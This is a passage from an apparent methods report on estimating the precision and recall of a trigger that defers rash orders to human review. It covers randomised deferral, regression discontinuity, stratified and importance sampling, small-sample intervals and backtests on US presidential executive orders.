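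Palomba and colleagues regard deferring cases to a human expert at random as impractical or unethical in the systems they study. Their objection is weaker for low-stakes orders close to the threshold, because the organisation has little idea whether holding such an order helps, and a wrong random choice would lose someone an afternoon or a few hundred dollars.

Suppose the trigger scores each order out of 100 and normally defers those that score 70 or more. For a year, every low-stakes order that scores between 65 and 75 is instead deferred or released at random, with equal probability. If 20% of the released orders and 12% of the deferred ones go badly, deferral prevents about eight bad results per 100 orders of this kind.

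The lottery also narrows the range for precision. Suppose 40 of the year's 100 orders at or above the threshold were in the lottery, 20 of them were sent immediately, and five of those went badly. Then about 10 of the 40 would have gone badly if all had been sent immediately. The trigger held the other 60. If 33 of them went out late, three of them badly, and 27 never went out, then between three and 30 of the 60 would have gone badly. Together, these give a precision between 13% and 40%. But 20 released orders is a very small sample. Allowing for chance, the 10 could be anything from five to about 20, which cancels most of the narrowing until several years of results have accumulated.

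The comparison assumes that only the lottery determines which orders are held. Managers will be tempted to release held orders they think are urgent, and if they do, the comparison is no longer valid. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the order sizes, departments and times of day in the two groups, and by counting the orders whose treatment didn't match the draw.

A hospital trial shows why the stakes must be low and why someone must have the power to stop the experiment. According to Penn Medicine, researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to a nearly unavoidable block on a risky pair of drugs or to the existing pharmacist checks. Clinicians didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes after 57.2% of alerts with the block, compared with 13.5% with the usual checks. After six months, the ethics board halted the trial because four patients in the blocked group had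 their treatment delayed. Counting only the orders the block stopped would have missed this harm.

In a gentler version, the lottery decides who sees a warning, and the issuer still decides what to do with the order. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release people after arrest or require cash bail. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw a recommendation from a risk-scoring tool. The judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown its recommendation, but made wrong decisions at about the same rate.

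It may seem odd that they could compare error rates at all, since nobody knows what the people held on bail would have done if released. The trick is that the unknown part cancels out. Here is how it would work for 1,000 orders, half of them with a notice that invites the issuer to wait:

| | No notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer sent at once, went well | 465 | 441 |
| Issuer sent at once, went badly | 15 | 9 |
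| Issuer chose to hold | 20 | 50 |

Because the lottery formed the groups, each began with about the same number of orders that would have gone well if sent at once. Issuers in the notice group sent 24 fewer of these orders, so they must have held about 24 more. By the same reasoning, they held about six more orders that would have gone badly. So about six of the 30 extra holds the notice produced, or 20%, were worthwhile. The evaluator can calculate this share without knowing what any particular held order would have done.

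The calculation requires the notice to affect results only through the issuer's decision. Staff who know that an order came with a notice may carry it out more carefully, so they shouldn't be told. To check, the evaluator can look at routine orders such as payroll, which issuers send whatever the notice says. If those turn out better in the notice group, the notice is affecting results in some other way. D'Amour also points out that the treatment of one case must not affect the results of others. An issuer who sees many notices may start to draft every order more carefully. In that case the lottery should assign issuers instead of orders, and the organisation will need more issuers.

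### Orders just above and below the threshold

An organisation that won't use a lottery can still learn something by comparing results just above and just below its trigger's cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design. If the trigger holds payments above $50,000, a payment of $50,500 waits and one of $49,500 doesn't, though the two are otherwise much alike.

Palomba and colleagues distinguish two scenarios by what the evaluator can see. In the first, the AI model's answer is available even for the cases that went to a human, so the evaluator can compare both answers and calculate the effect of deferral on each case. Only a few orders allow this. For a deferred order to buy shares, the evaluator can use market data to find what the shares would have cost on the day the order was given. For a deletion, an AI agent can run the order on a copy of the files to see what would disappear.

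An overall figure can also hide the effect of deferral. Palomba and colleagues prove that the change in a whole system's accuracy equals the effect on deferred cases multiplied by the share of cases deferred. The invented organisation defers 5% of its 2,000 orders. If deferral prevents 14 bad results per 100 deferred orders, the overall rate of bad results falls by only 0.7 percentage points, which a manager could easily mistake for noise.

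In the second scenario, which fits most orders, the model's answers are missing for the deferred cases. The evaluator can then estimate the effect only at the cutoff:

effect at the cutoff = (average result just above it) − (average result just below it)

Larger payments may be riskier even without deferral, so the evaluator fits a line to the results on each side of the cutoff and compares the two lines' values at the cutoff. If 11% of payments go badly there according to the lower line and 6% according to the upper line, deferral prevents about five bad results per 100 payments at the cutoff. The 11% is also an estimate of the trigger's precision for borderline payments, since about 11% of those just above the cutoff would have gone badly without deferral.

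This comparison works only if deferral is the only thing that changes abruptly at the cutoff. The invented organisation already requires a second signature to end a contract worth more than $50,000. If the trigger used the same figure for contracts, the comparison would mix the effect of deferral with the effect of the second signature. A cutoff of $60,000 would avoid the problem.

Issuers can also invalidate it by splitting a payment in two or reducing the amount to $49,900. Palomba and colleagues recommend three checks, which can be adapted to orders as follows.

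- Count the orders on each side of the cutoff. A pile-up just below it suggests that issuers are dodging the trigger.
- Compare features that deferral can't have influenced, such as the issuer's department or the hour of the order. These shouldn't jump.
- Pretend that the cutoff is $40,000 and repeat the analysis. If results jump there too, something other than deferral can produce jumps.

An evaluator who finds a problem should drop the estimate, but passing all three checks doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

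The method also needs far more borderline orders than most organisations have. Palomba and colleagues tried it on four sets of real data, with roughly 900 to 5,000 test cases each, and most of the estimated effects at the cutoff were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They suggest small samples as one reason. Another is that the humans and the models may have been about equally good on borderline cases. An organisation with 100 deferrals a year, perhaps 15 of them near the cutoff, is unlikely to get clearer estimates.

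Manski's more basic complaint is that designs of this kind give credible answers only for cases near the threshold, so researchers study what they can measure instead of what they need to know. This is a fair complaint about estimating precision, because the orders that matter most are usually those furthest above the cutoff. But an organisation deciding where to put the cutoff needs the estimate near it. If deferral still clearly helps at $50,000, the cutoff should probably be lower, and if it does harm there, the cutoff should be higher. Palomba and colleagues add that where similar groups operate with different cutoffs, an evaluator can estimate effects for the cases in between. Two departments with cutoffs of $30,000 and $70,000 could provide estimates for much of the range between those amounts, provided that their orders follow similar patterns.

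This design is the least troublesome ethically, since the organisation only follows its own rule. Keeping the cutoff secret so that nobody can dodge it would conflict with the openness that separates deferral from stalling.

### Similar orders carried out elsewhere

Another office may have immediately carried out the kind of order that this office defers. If 20% of urgent contract cancellations in the northern office went badly, that is some evidence of how the cancellations that the southern office deferred would have gone.

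Manski shows how to use such evidence without treating it as exact. Each group's data give a range for the true rate that requires no assumptions. If the true rate is the same in every group, it must lie where all the ranges overlap. In Manski's example, the records of three doctors put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. These ranges overlap only between 50% and 60%. The two wider ranges set both limits, so the evaluator shouldn't discard an office merely because its range is wide.

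Offices that defer few orders are the most informative because they have the most recorded results from orders carried out promptly. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences between decision-makers, for example between judges who release more or fewer defendants. An evaluator could similarly apply a stricter trigger to the most permissive office's past records and count how many of the orders that trigger would have deferred went badly.

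All this assumes that similar-looking orders carry similar risks. If one office's range is 5% to 20% and another's is 30% to 45%, no single rate fits both, so the assumption has failed unless the samples are so small that chance could explain the gap. Overlapping ranges support the assumption only weakly. The northern office, for example, may look permissive because its managers talk issuers out of bad orders before anything is logged. D'Amour calls such unrecorded considerations "intangibles", and comparing files can't adjust for them.

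Outside records may contain personal or commercial secrets that their owners never agreed to share, so the evaluator should ask for counts instead of the records where possible. No one should delay introducing a useful trigger in one office just to keep that office as a comparison.

### Forecasts recorded before the outcome

The remaining option is to ask people for forecasts. After an order arrives but before the trigger acts on it, a forecaster estimates how likely it is to go badly if carried out at once and if deferred. The log stores both estimates with a time stamp. Hindsight can't affect these forecasts, but it can affect estimates that reviewers make later from a frozen file.

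The forecasts replace the missing outcomes for the 45 orders that never went out. If the forecasts average 40%, about 18 of those orders would have gone badly, and outcome-based precision is (5 + 18) / 100, or 23%.

This figure depends on how accurate the forecasters are. An evaluator can test them on orders that went out immediately. Among those with forecasts near 40%, about 40% should have gone badly. If 60% did, the forecasts are too low. But forecasters who are accurate on ordinary orders may be less accurate on deferred ones, which are larger, stranger and harder to undo. Orders above the threshold that were released by lottery are a much fairer test, so it helps to combine forecasts with random deferral. If that test suggests the true average could be between 30% and 50%, the estimate of precision becomes 19% to 28%.

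The forecaster shouldn't be the issuer, who has a reason to defend the order, or anyone who gains if the trigger succeeds. An AI model could cheaply make forecasts for all 2,000 orders, and the evaluator could test it in the same way. Few historical orders have forecasts made at the time, which weakens most claims about what a president's blocked order would have done.

If a forecaster writes that an order has a 90% chance of injuring people, the evaluator can't ethically keep the forecast sealed and wait to see whether it was right. The rules should specify in advance which forecasts go straight to a person with the authority to act, and those orders must be removed from the prompt group. Forecasts may also come up later in a lawsuit, and forecasters who fear this will write 10% when they mean 40%.

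### What a randomised pause did on Twitter

The largest of these tests of a pause comes from social media. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a prompt that interrupted people as they were about to post an offensive reply. Posts aren't orders, and the pause lasted only as long as the user took to click a button. Still, the experiment contains most of what an evaluation of a trigger needs: a written criterion, a prior check of that criterion, a randomised comparison and a log of what people did next. (Twitter paid for the research and employed all three researchers at the time.)

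A language model scored each English-language reply for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. When a reply reached a set score, the user saw its text again with a choice to post, edit or delete it. Nobody received more than two prompts a day. Before the experiment, Katsaros and colleagues had five people label each of 1,929 sampled posts that met the criterion. By majority vote, 95% were toxic.

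The experiment ran for six weeks from February 26, 2021 and covered 219,052 users. The first time a user wrote a reply that met the criterion, Twitter randomly assigned them to see the prompts or never see them. Users sent 69% of the prompted posts unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%.

| Measure | No prompts | Prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies sent per user | 6.20 | 5.80 | −6.4% |
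| All replies sent per user | 198.79 | 201.47 | not significant |
| Posts deleted per user | 17.96 | 18.02 | not significant |
| Users who wrote at least five flagged replies | 9,450 | 8,232 | −12.9% |
| Offensive share of the answers to flagged replies | 3.1% | 2.9% | −5.8% |

The pause made people somewhat less offensive without making them post less. It also seems to have had a lasting effect, since prompted users were less likely to write further replies that met the criterion. (Katsaros and colleagues' discussion puts the drop in users with five or more at 20%, but their own counts give 12.9%.)

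In a sample of 100 revisions, 37% made the post less offensive, 60% left it about as offensive, often with asterisks in the swear words, and 3% made it worse. Editing therefore made about 8% of all prompted posts less offensive. Users cancelled another 9%, so the prompt led directly to a better result about 17% of the time.

Katsaros and colleagues expected prompted users to delete fewer posts afterwards, because they would send fewer that they regretted, but deletions didn't change. The prompt may have stopped few posts that people would have regretted, or the measure may have missed the effect because it counted deletions of every kind of post.

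None of these results is the trigger's precision. The 95% comes closest, but it is the share of flagged posts that other people found toxic, and plenty of people would stand by their insults after reflection. The 31% of posts that users cancelled or revised includes edits that changed nothing and leaves out people who clicked through without thinking. The 6.4% measures the effect of pausing, which is how much the prompts reduced the amount of offensive material users sent. A trigger can be right 95% of the time and still have a small effect if most people post anyway.

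Averaging over users also hides part of the effect, just as averaging over all orders does in an organisation. Users in the prompted group wrote an average of about 1.9 flagged replies each and sent 0.4 fewer offensive replies each than the other users. This is a reduction of roughly one offensive reply for every five flagged replies, including later offensive replies that users never wrote.

Users cancelled 11% of posts at their first prompt and fewer at each later one, while the share they sent unchanged rose. This pattern held even among people who eventually saw five or more prompts, who had reacted to their first much like everyone else. An organisation that tests a trigger for a month may therefore overestimate its effect over a year, and should report results separately for each issuer's first, second and later deferrals.

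Because the experiment had only two groups, it can't separate the value of the criterion from the value of being interrupted. Raw reversal rates have the same problem. An organisation could add a third group whose issuers are paused as often as the trigger would pause them, but on randomly chosen low-stakes orders. The difference in value between the trigger's pauses and the random ones, on orders of similar stakes, measures what the criterion adds.

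## Finding the rash orders that were missed and working with few cases

The invented organisation's trigger deferred 28 rash orders. Its recall is 93% if it missed two others and 20% if it missed 112, but the log of deferrals would be the same in both cases. The evaluator has to read some of the 1,900 undeferred orders to estimate how many rash ones the trigger missed.

Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, faced this problem with an AI classifier that sorts passages from online platforms' rules into categories such as scams or unsafe products. One person read 60 passages that the classifier had categorised and 15 that it had not. The sample included both kinds because a purely random sample would have contained too few relevant passages to estimate precision, and categorised passages alone could not have been used to measure recall. None of the 15 belonged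 in a category, so recall measured by whole passages was 100%, though Ranucci and colleagues call this weak evidence.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of the undeferred orders are rash, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include no rash order is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. With 15 clean passages, up to 18% of the passages the classifier passed over could be ones it should have flagged. With 50 clean orders the limit is 5.8%, or about 110 of the 1,900 orders, so recall could be as low as 20%.

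| Orders reviewed, none rash | Upper limit | Most misses among 1,900 | Lowest recall | Chance of a clean sample if there are 12 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 110 | 20% | 73% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 56 | 33% | 52% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 19 | 60% | 13% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 9 | 75% | 1% |

As the last column shows, finding no misses in a sample of 50 orders is weak evidence that few rash orders were missed. The organisation has 12 misses, and a sample of that size would still contain none of them about three times in four. Reading 300 orders would raise the floor from 20% to about 60%, but would take a panel of three about 300 hours in total, at 20 minutes per order for each reviewer.

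Both floors are calculated as if the count of 28 confirmed catches were exact. If reviewers' errors mean the true count could be anywhere from 17 to 35, the 60% floor could be anywhere from 47% to 65%.

Some published formulas give a higher limit for the same data. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an AI model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It uses the two-sided exact interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula. Fifty clean orders then give a limit of 7.1% and a recall floor of 17%. The one-sided limit is right if the only worry is many misses, but the evaluator should choose between the two limits before seeing the sample.

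A sample of 300 will usually contain one or two misses. If reviewers find two, the best estimate is 2/300 of 1,900, or about 13 misses, for a recall of 69%. The exact 95% interval runs from about two misses to 45, so recall lies between 38% and 93%. That range is disappointingly wide for 300 hours of work, which is the main reason to sample more cleverly.

A targeted search can also put an upper limit on recall. If the trigger caught 28 rash orders, and staff tips, complaints and lawsuits turn up six more that it missed, recall is at most 28 out of 34, or 82%. Nazeri and colleagues use the same logic when they steer a model towards harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities of the ones they find. The true rate of harmful answers can't be lower than that sum. A lower limit on recall still requires random sampling, because nobody knows how many rash orders the search failed to find.

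The sample must also be random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking AI answers with a limited number of human labels, separates what the labels establish by themselves from what the sampling method adds. If a manager picks 300 orders for review and all are sound, the labels alone leave 1,600 orders unknown. All of those could be rash, so recall could be under 2%. The figure of 60% is justified only if the 300 orders were chosen at random.

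### Reading more where misses are likely

Most undeferred orders are things like stationery purchases and shift changes, and reading them uses up the panel's time. The evaluator can instead divide the orders into groups (strata), sample more heavily from the suspicious ones, and correct for the imbalance afterwards. If group j contains N orders, reviewers read n of them at random and x turn out to be rash, then:

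estimated misses = sum over all groups of N × x / n

Suppose 200 of the 1,900 orders look suspicious because someone wrote them in under five minutes or sent them late at night. Reviewers read 100 of these and 200 of the other 1,700, so each suspicious order they read represents 2 orders and each of the others represents 8.5. If they find four rash orders in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 4 × 2 + 1 × 8.5 = 16.5 misses, and estimated recall is 63%. An evaluator who forgot the weights would scale up the five rash orders found in 300 to about 32 misses and report recall of 47%.

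If nine of the 12 actual misses are among the 200 suspicious orders, this design halves the variance of the estimate. A simple random sample would need more than 500 orders to be as precise.

Recall should be calculated from weighted counts, rather than by averaging the recall of each group. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (Gray, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) averages a combined score of precision and recall across groups, weighted by group size. That method would be badly misleading for a trigger, because recall is by definition 100% among deferred orders and 0% among undeferred ones. The weighted average recall would equal the share of orders deferred, here 5%, however many rash orders the trigger missed.

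Their simulation does show how much uneven sampling can help. The Reserve Bank of Australia wanted to know how well a language model picks out paragraphs about wages from its notes of interviews with firms, and only about 7% of paragraphs qualify. Gray and colleagues simulated drawing 600 paragraphs either at random or as 60 from each of ten bands of the model's score. The spread of the recall estimate fell from 0.034 to 0.014. (They label these figures variances, but a random sample of 600 would contain about 42 relevant paragraphs, and 0.034 is almost exactly the standard deviation to expect from 42. If so, the gain is equivalent to about six times as many labels.)

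Taking equal numbers from every group is sometimes a poor choice. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of 8,000 answers by GPT-5.5, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, because most of the answers fell into one or two groups. Taking numbers in proportion to group size cut the error to 2.46 points. The ideal division, Neyman allocation, gives more labels to groups that are both large and mixed. It cut the error to 2.41 points, but it requires knowing in advance how mixed each group is.

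A pilot can supply that knowledge. Choi and colleagues label about ten items from each group, use the results to decide where the remaining labels should go, and then count the pilot separately in the estimate. The estimated total for a group is the number of rash orders reviewers found in the pilot, plus the rate of rash orders in the second sample multiplied by the number of orders outside the pilot. Averaging the two samples together can bias the result, because what reviewers found in the pilot influenced how many orders they read later.

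Concentrating the sample on suspicious orders can lower the recall an evaluator can guarantee. The reviewers in the example read only 200 of the 1,700 ordinary orders, so if they had found no missed rash orders in either group, up to 25 could remain and the recall floor would be 53%. A simple random sample of the same size gives a floor of 60%. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that proportional sampling gives the best worst-case guarantee, while Neyman allocation gives the best estimate. An evaluator who has to promise a regulator a minimum recall should therefore spread the sample out, and one who wants the best estimate should concentrate it.

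### Giving each order its own chance of review

Importance sampling takes the idea further by giving every order its own chance of selection, based on a suspicion score. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine it with groups. The evaluator divides the orders into groups, gives each group a share of the reviews in proportion to its size, and draws within each group with probabilities that rise with the score. Write q for the chance that a single draw from a group picks a particular order. Then:

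estimated misses = sum over all groups of (1/n) × (sum of 1/q over the rash orders found)

With 200 draws from the 1,700 ordinary orders, a rash order with an average chance of selection counts as 8.5 misses, as before, and one with three times that chance counts as 2.8.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six sets of data. The set closest to the present problem is a private one of 342,035 cases in which the model was wrong 0.44% of the time (the invented organisation's misses are 0.63% of undeferred orders). With 500 labels, the combined method was 6.3 times as efficient as random sampling, so a random sample would need roughly six times as many labels to match it. Importance sampling alone was 4.2 times as efficient as random sampling, and grouping alone 2.6 times. On a small set of breast cancer cases, the scores were misleading and importance sampling alone did slightly worse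 than random sampling, but adding groups raised its efficiency to 1.65 times that of random sampling. On a set of handwritten digits with 80 labels, the combined method was less efficient than importance sampling alone, at 2.2 times random sampling compared with 3.4.

The trigger's own score is a poor guide to the rash orders it missed, because those orders scored too low to be deferred. The evaluator needs other clues to find them, such as how long the issuer took or whether anyone else saw a draft. An order can also be made more likely to be picked for review if it was followed by a complaint or a loss, provided that the reviewers who judge it don't know why they received it.

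The other danger is an order with a very small chance of selection. If an order with a tenth of the average chance is drawn and proves rash, it alone adds 85 misses to the estimate. If every order has at least half the average chance, no single rash order drawn from this group can add more than about 17.

Having an AI reviewer read every order may not save much human labelling. Choi and colleagues examined a similar method for exam questions, in which one model judges another's answers and people label just enough of them to measure the judge's errors. Even on idealised assumptions, this needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only six of 56 pairings of models on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. When misses are rare, a small mistake about the reviewer's false alarm rate can also greatly change the estimate. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of rash orders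 and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. It would flag about 47 of the 1,900, and correcting for its errors would recover the 12 misses. But an evaluator who believed the false alarm rate was 1.5% would estimate 24. The AI's ratings are much safer as the suspicion score used to choose which orders people read, because a bad score then makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

### Ten grave orders in a decade

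Sampling doesn't help with the gravest orders, the ones that could ruin the organisation or cost lives. There may be only ten in a decade, so the panel should read them all. Suppose the trigger deferred all ten and the panel calls seven rash. Precision on grave orders is then 70%, but a wide range of true rates is consistent with seven out of ten.

The textbook confidence interval assumes that the estimate follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show by simulation that this interval is too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 cases, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With very few cases, the method can produce nonsensical intervals.

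| Method (95% interval) | 7 rash of 10 | 10 rash of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 42% to 98% | 100% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 35% to 93% | 69% to 100% |
| Wilson score | 40% to 89% | 72% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 39% to 89% | 72% to 99.8% |

The exact interval contains every true rate at which the observed count would not be too surprising. Seven or more rash orders in ten would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 35%, and seven or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 93%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson or Bayesian intervals because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. For a grave order, erring on the wide side is probably fine.

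A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which represents what the evaluator believed before seeing the cases. The prior works like imaginary orders added to the real ones. The uniform prior in the table adds one rash order and one sound one, so the estimate is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 67%. An evaluator who expected grave orders to resemble routine ones might add ten imaginary orders, three of them rash. The estimate is then (7 + 3) / (10 + 10), or 50%, with an interval from 29% to 71%.

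The same ten cases therefore give an estimate of 67% or 50%, depending on the prior. With 100 real orders, 70 of them rash, the two priors would give 70% and 66%, so the choice between them would matter little. With only ten, the evaluator should publish both estimates.

All of these intervals assume that the ten orders are independent, which they often aren't. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals are also inaccurate when evaluators ignore clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. Grave orders cluster by the director who issued them. If two directors gave five each, and the correlation between orders by the same director is 0.5, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as it would be for independent orders, so the ten orders give only as much information as about 3.3 independent ones.

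A trigger that looks for large and irreversible orders will defer every grave one. Its recall on grave orders is therefore 100% by construction, and its precision equals the share of grave orders that are rash. The 70% in the example reflects how often the organisation's leaders give rash grave orders. It doesn't measure whether the trigger can separate those from sound ones. To test that, the evaluator needs a trigger that would let some grave orders through.

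### Comparing two triggers on the same orders

An organisation can choose between two triggers without knowing either one's exact precision. It can run both on the same frozen files and look only at the orders that one defers and the other releases, since the rest can't show which trigger is better.

Suppose the triggers disagree on six of the ten grave orders, and the first is right on all six. If the triggers were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the chance of all six going the same way, in either direction, would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. With five disagreements, it would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06. If six disagreements split five to one, the chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would be 0.22.

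At the usual 0.05 threshold, then, fewer than six disagreements can never show a significant difference, however one-sided they are. Two triggers that differ on four of ten grave orders aren't worth testing this way, and it is better to know that before convening a panel.

The count also gives both kinds of error equal weight. If seven of the ten orders are rash, a trigger that defers everything is right on seven, and it could score higher than a more discriminating trigger that lets two rash orders through. The evaluator should therefore list disagreements on rash orders separately from those on sound orders.

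### Using lesser orders as evidence about grave ones

The organisation makes about 1,000 deferrals in a decade, and some of what it learns from them may apply to the ten grave ones. Pooling (or partial pooling) is a compromise between treating grave orders as a world of their own and treating them like any others. Bowyer and colleagues use a model of this kind for groups of test questions. Each group has its own success rate, the groups' rates vary around an overall rate, and a number d expresses how closely they stick to it. For a given overall rate and a given d, the estimate for one group is:

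(rash orders in the group + d × overall rate) / (orders in the group + d)

With an overall precision of 28%, the estimate for the grave orders is 63% if d is 2, 49% if d is 10 and 32% if d is 100. In effect, d is the number of imaginary routine orders the evaluator adds. The model can estimate d from the data only if there are many groups to compare. An organisation with three levels of stakes will get an answer that depends mostly on its prior for d.

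Before pooling, the evaluator should test whether routine orders predict grave ones at all. If the routine rate of 28% applied to grave orders, the chance of seven or more rash ones in ten would be about 0.7%, so the routine rate plainly doesn't carry over, and a d of 100 would be indefensible. Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because four rash orders in ten would be consistent with 28% but also with any true rate from 12% to 74%.

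A stronger test uses the levels in between, where there are more cases. Suppose reviews over several years put the trigger's recall at 80% for orders worth under $10,000 (200 of 250 rash orders) and 54% for those worth $10,000 to $100,000 (70 of 130). Recall at the lower level didn't predict recall at the next one up, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting recall at the top. If recall instead stayed near 80% through four or five levels, we could reasonably expect similar recall at the next, though grave orders may still differ in kind. They pass through more hands, have longer memos, and come from more senior people, who are harder to contradict.

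Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. They consider the chance that the next case will be of a kind not seen in the sample, and show that no method can estimate it to within a fixed percentage of its true value for every possible pattern of cases. The theorem is about how often unseen kinds of event occur, not how well a trigger handles them. But an evaluator who can't say how often a new kind of grave order will arise can hardly use routine data alone to vouch for how a trigger will perform on such orders.

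### Near misses and close reading

Another way to get more cases is to count near misses, such as drafts that a lawyer talked the issuer out of, orders that a deputy caught before they went out, and orders that did no damage only through luck. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery*, a review of surgical safety, gives the reasoning: disasters are rarely abrupt and usually follow missed cues, delayed decisions and lapses in communication. An organisation with ten grave orders might have 40 near misses, and the evaluator can run the trigger on all of them.

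As with the hospital near misses, this works only if the caught orders have the same causes as the harmful ones. If deputies are good at spotting orders written in anger but poor at spotting overconfident ones, a trigger based on signs of anger will score well on the caught orders but could still miss a harmful overconfident one. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the caught orders with the few rash orders that nobody caught.

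*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can learn when they have little past experience to draw on. They can experience a rare event more richly, or simulate experience they never had. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) applies the first strategy to aviation, where there are fewer accidents to learn from. It recommends treating a single incident as a detailed story instead of one data point, and having people with different expertise interpret it.

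A detailed account of a grave order would record who objected and when, what the issuer read, which options nobody raised, and what a pause would have changed hour by hour. It can reveal things that percentages can't. For example, if the issuer spent a three-day hold defending the order to allies and never opened the legal advice, that one case is enough to justify changing the notice to require a response to the advice.

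Twenty observations about a single order are still one case. They share the same issuer, week and crisis, so they don't narrow the interval of 35% to 93%. March and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they observed don't guarantee valid knowledge or agreement about what happened.

Agreement among reviewers can itself be a problem. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* follows four parties after the ferry Estonia sank in 1994. It distinguishes valid lessons, which help people understand and predict, from reliable ones, which are stable and shared. Politics affected the balance between the two, and most of the lessons were only partly valid and partly shared. An organisation reviewing its worst order of the decade should expect the same, since the people who backed the order are often still there. It can ask several reviewers to write separate accounts before they meet, and keep any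 conflicting accounts.

### Tuning and testing on the same cases

If designers adjust a trigger until it handles a set of grave orders well, its score on those same orders is no evidence of how well it will handle new ones. Because there are so few grave orders, designers will want to use all of them for both adjusting and testing the trigger.

A trigger with no skill, which is right about any given order half the time, has about a 5% chance of being right on eight or more of ten grave orders. If designers test 20 such triggers that err independently, the chance that at least one is right on eight or more is about two in three. The designers would pick that one and report at least 80% accuracy, but it would be right on about five of the next ten orders. Trying 20 cutoffs, or 20 wordings of an instruction to an AI model, has a similar but weaker effect because the versions resemble each other.

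A common rule of thumb in statistics allows one adjustable feature for every ten cases of the rarer outcome. Seven rash orders and three sound ones are too few for even one feature, while a year's 40 rash orders would allow four. Two studies of historical crises that a designer might use contain 19 and 31 cases, so they can't support much tuning either.

Leaving one case out at a time helps somewhat. The designers tune the trigger on nine orders, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each order has been tested. They must redo every choice each time, including which features to consider, but they can't forget the tenth order while they work on the other nine. It is cleaner to use past grave orders only for design, freeze the trigger, and test it on orders given afterwards. That takes years, so in the meantime the organisation should describe its trigger as untested on grave orders and report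 how many versions it tried.

The same mistake can spoil the estimate of recall. Say reviewers read 300 undeferred orders and find two misses, both late-night payments to new suppliers. The designers add a rule that defers such payments, rerun the trigger on the same 300 orders, and find no misses. They can't use the rule of three on this result to claim a recall of at least 60%, because they wrote the new rule to catch those two orders. Other misses among the 1,600 unread orders may look nothing like them, and the designers can only estimate how many are left by drawing a fresh random sample.

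## Testing a trigger on historical orders

A backtest runs a trigger on old orders to see which ones it would have deferred. An evaluator can then try the trigger on hundreds of serious orders without waiting years for new ones. Most of the usable material comes from US presidents, who have issued nearly 16,000 executive orders (signed instructions to federal agencies) since 1789, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Executive Orders Overview* (2023). Researchers have collected many of these orders, along with other kinds of presidential instruction. But no collection marks which orders were rash, and each lacks something else a backtest needs.

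### What the collections contain

The most useful collection includes orders that no president issued. Rudalevige (2021), in *By executive order*, examined more than 500 executive orders from the 1930s onwards and more than 200 others that officials negotiated but no president issued. Some of the 200 are probably good examples of rash orders, since reflection stopped them. Officials may have dropped others because Congress passed a law on the subject or because two agencies couldn't agree on who would pay. Someone has to read the files to tell which orders were dropped for which reason.

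Many of those files come from central clearance, in which the president's budget office sends a draft order to other agencies for comment before the president signs it. *Central Clearance as Presidential Management* (Rudalevige, 2020) traces the practice to the 1930s and draws on clearance files in the National Archives. In 1962 the budget bureau's general counsel told the White House that orders sent through clearance went out faster and protected the president better than orders that bypassed it. Clearance is already a kind of pause, and most issued orders have passed through it.

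The date on an order doesn't reliably show whether it was rushed. Yale Journal on Regulation's *By Quasi-Legislative Order* quotes Rudalevige's remark that bureaucracy slows executive orders down in practice, though people tend to think of them as "mechanisms for rapid response". An order signed two days after a crisis may have been in draft for a year. A trigger meant to detect haste therefore needs the date of the first draft, which the published text doesn't give.

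Kaufman and Rogowski compiled the largest collection in *Presidential policymaking, 1877–2020*. It has 59,048 documents of nearly 50 kinds, which they sorted into executive orders, proclamations and memoranda. Many are routine or ceremonial, so the collection is good for estimating how often a trigger would fire on ordinary business. However, the documents are finished texts, which rarely show how the president reached the decision.

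Kaufman and Rogowski also estimate how significant each directive was, but using these estimates as the trigger's measure of size would be a mistake because it would build hindsight into the trigger. The estimates build on earlier scores for executive orders issued from 1947 to 2003, which combined 19 "raters" such as news outlets, law reviews and historical overviews. Some of the raters were writing years later and knew what the orders had led to. A model trained on 11,033 labelled documents then predicted the significance of the remaining documents from their wording.

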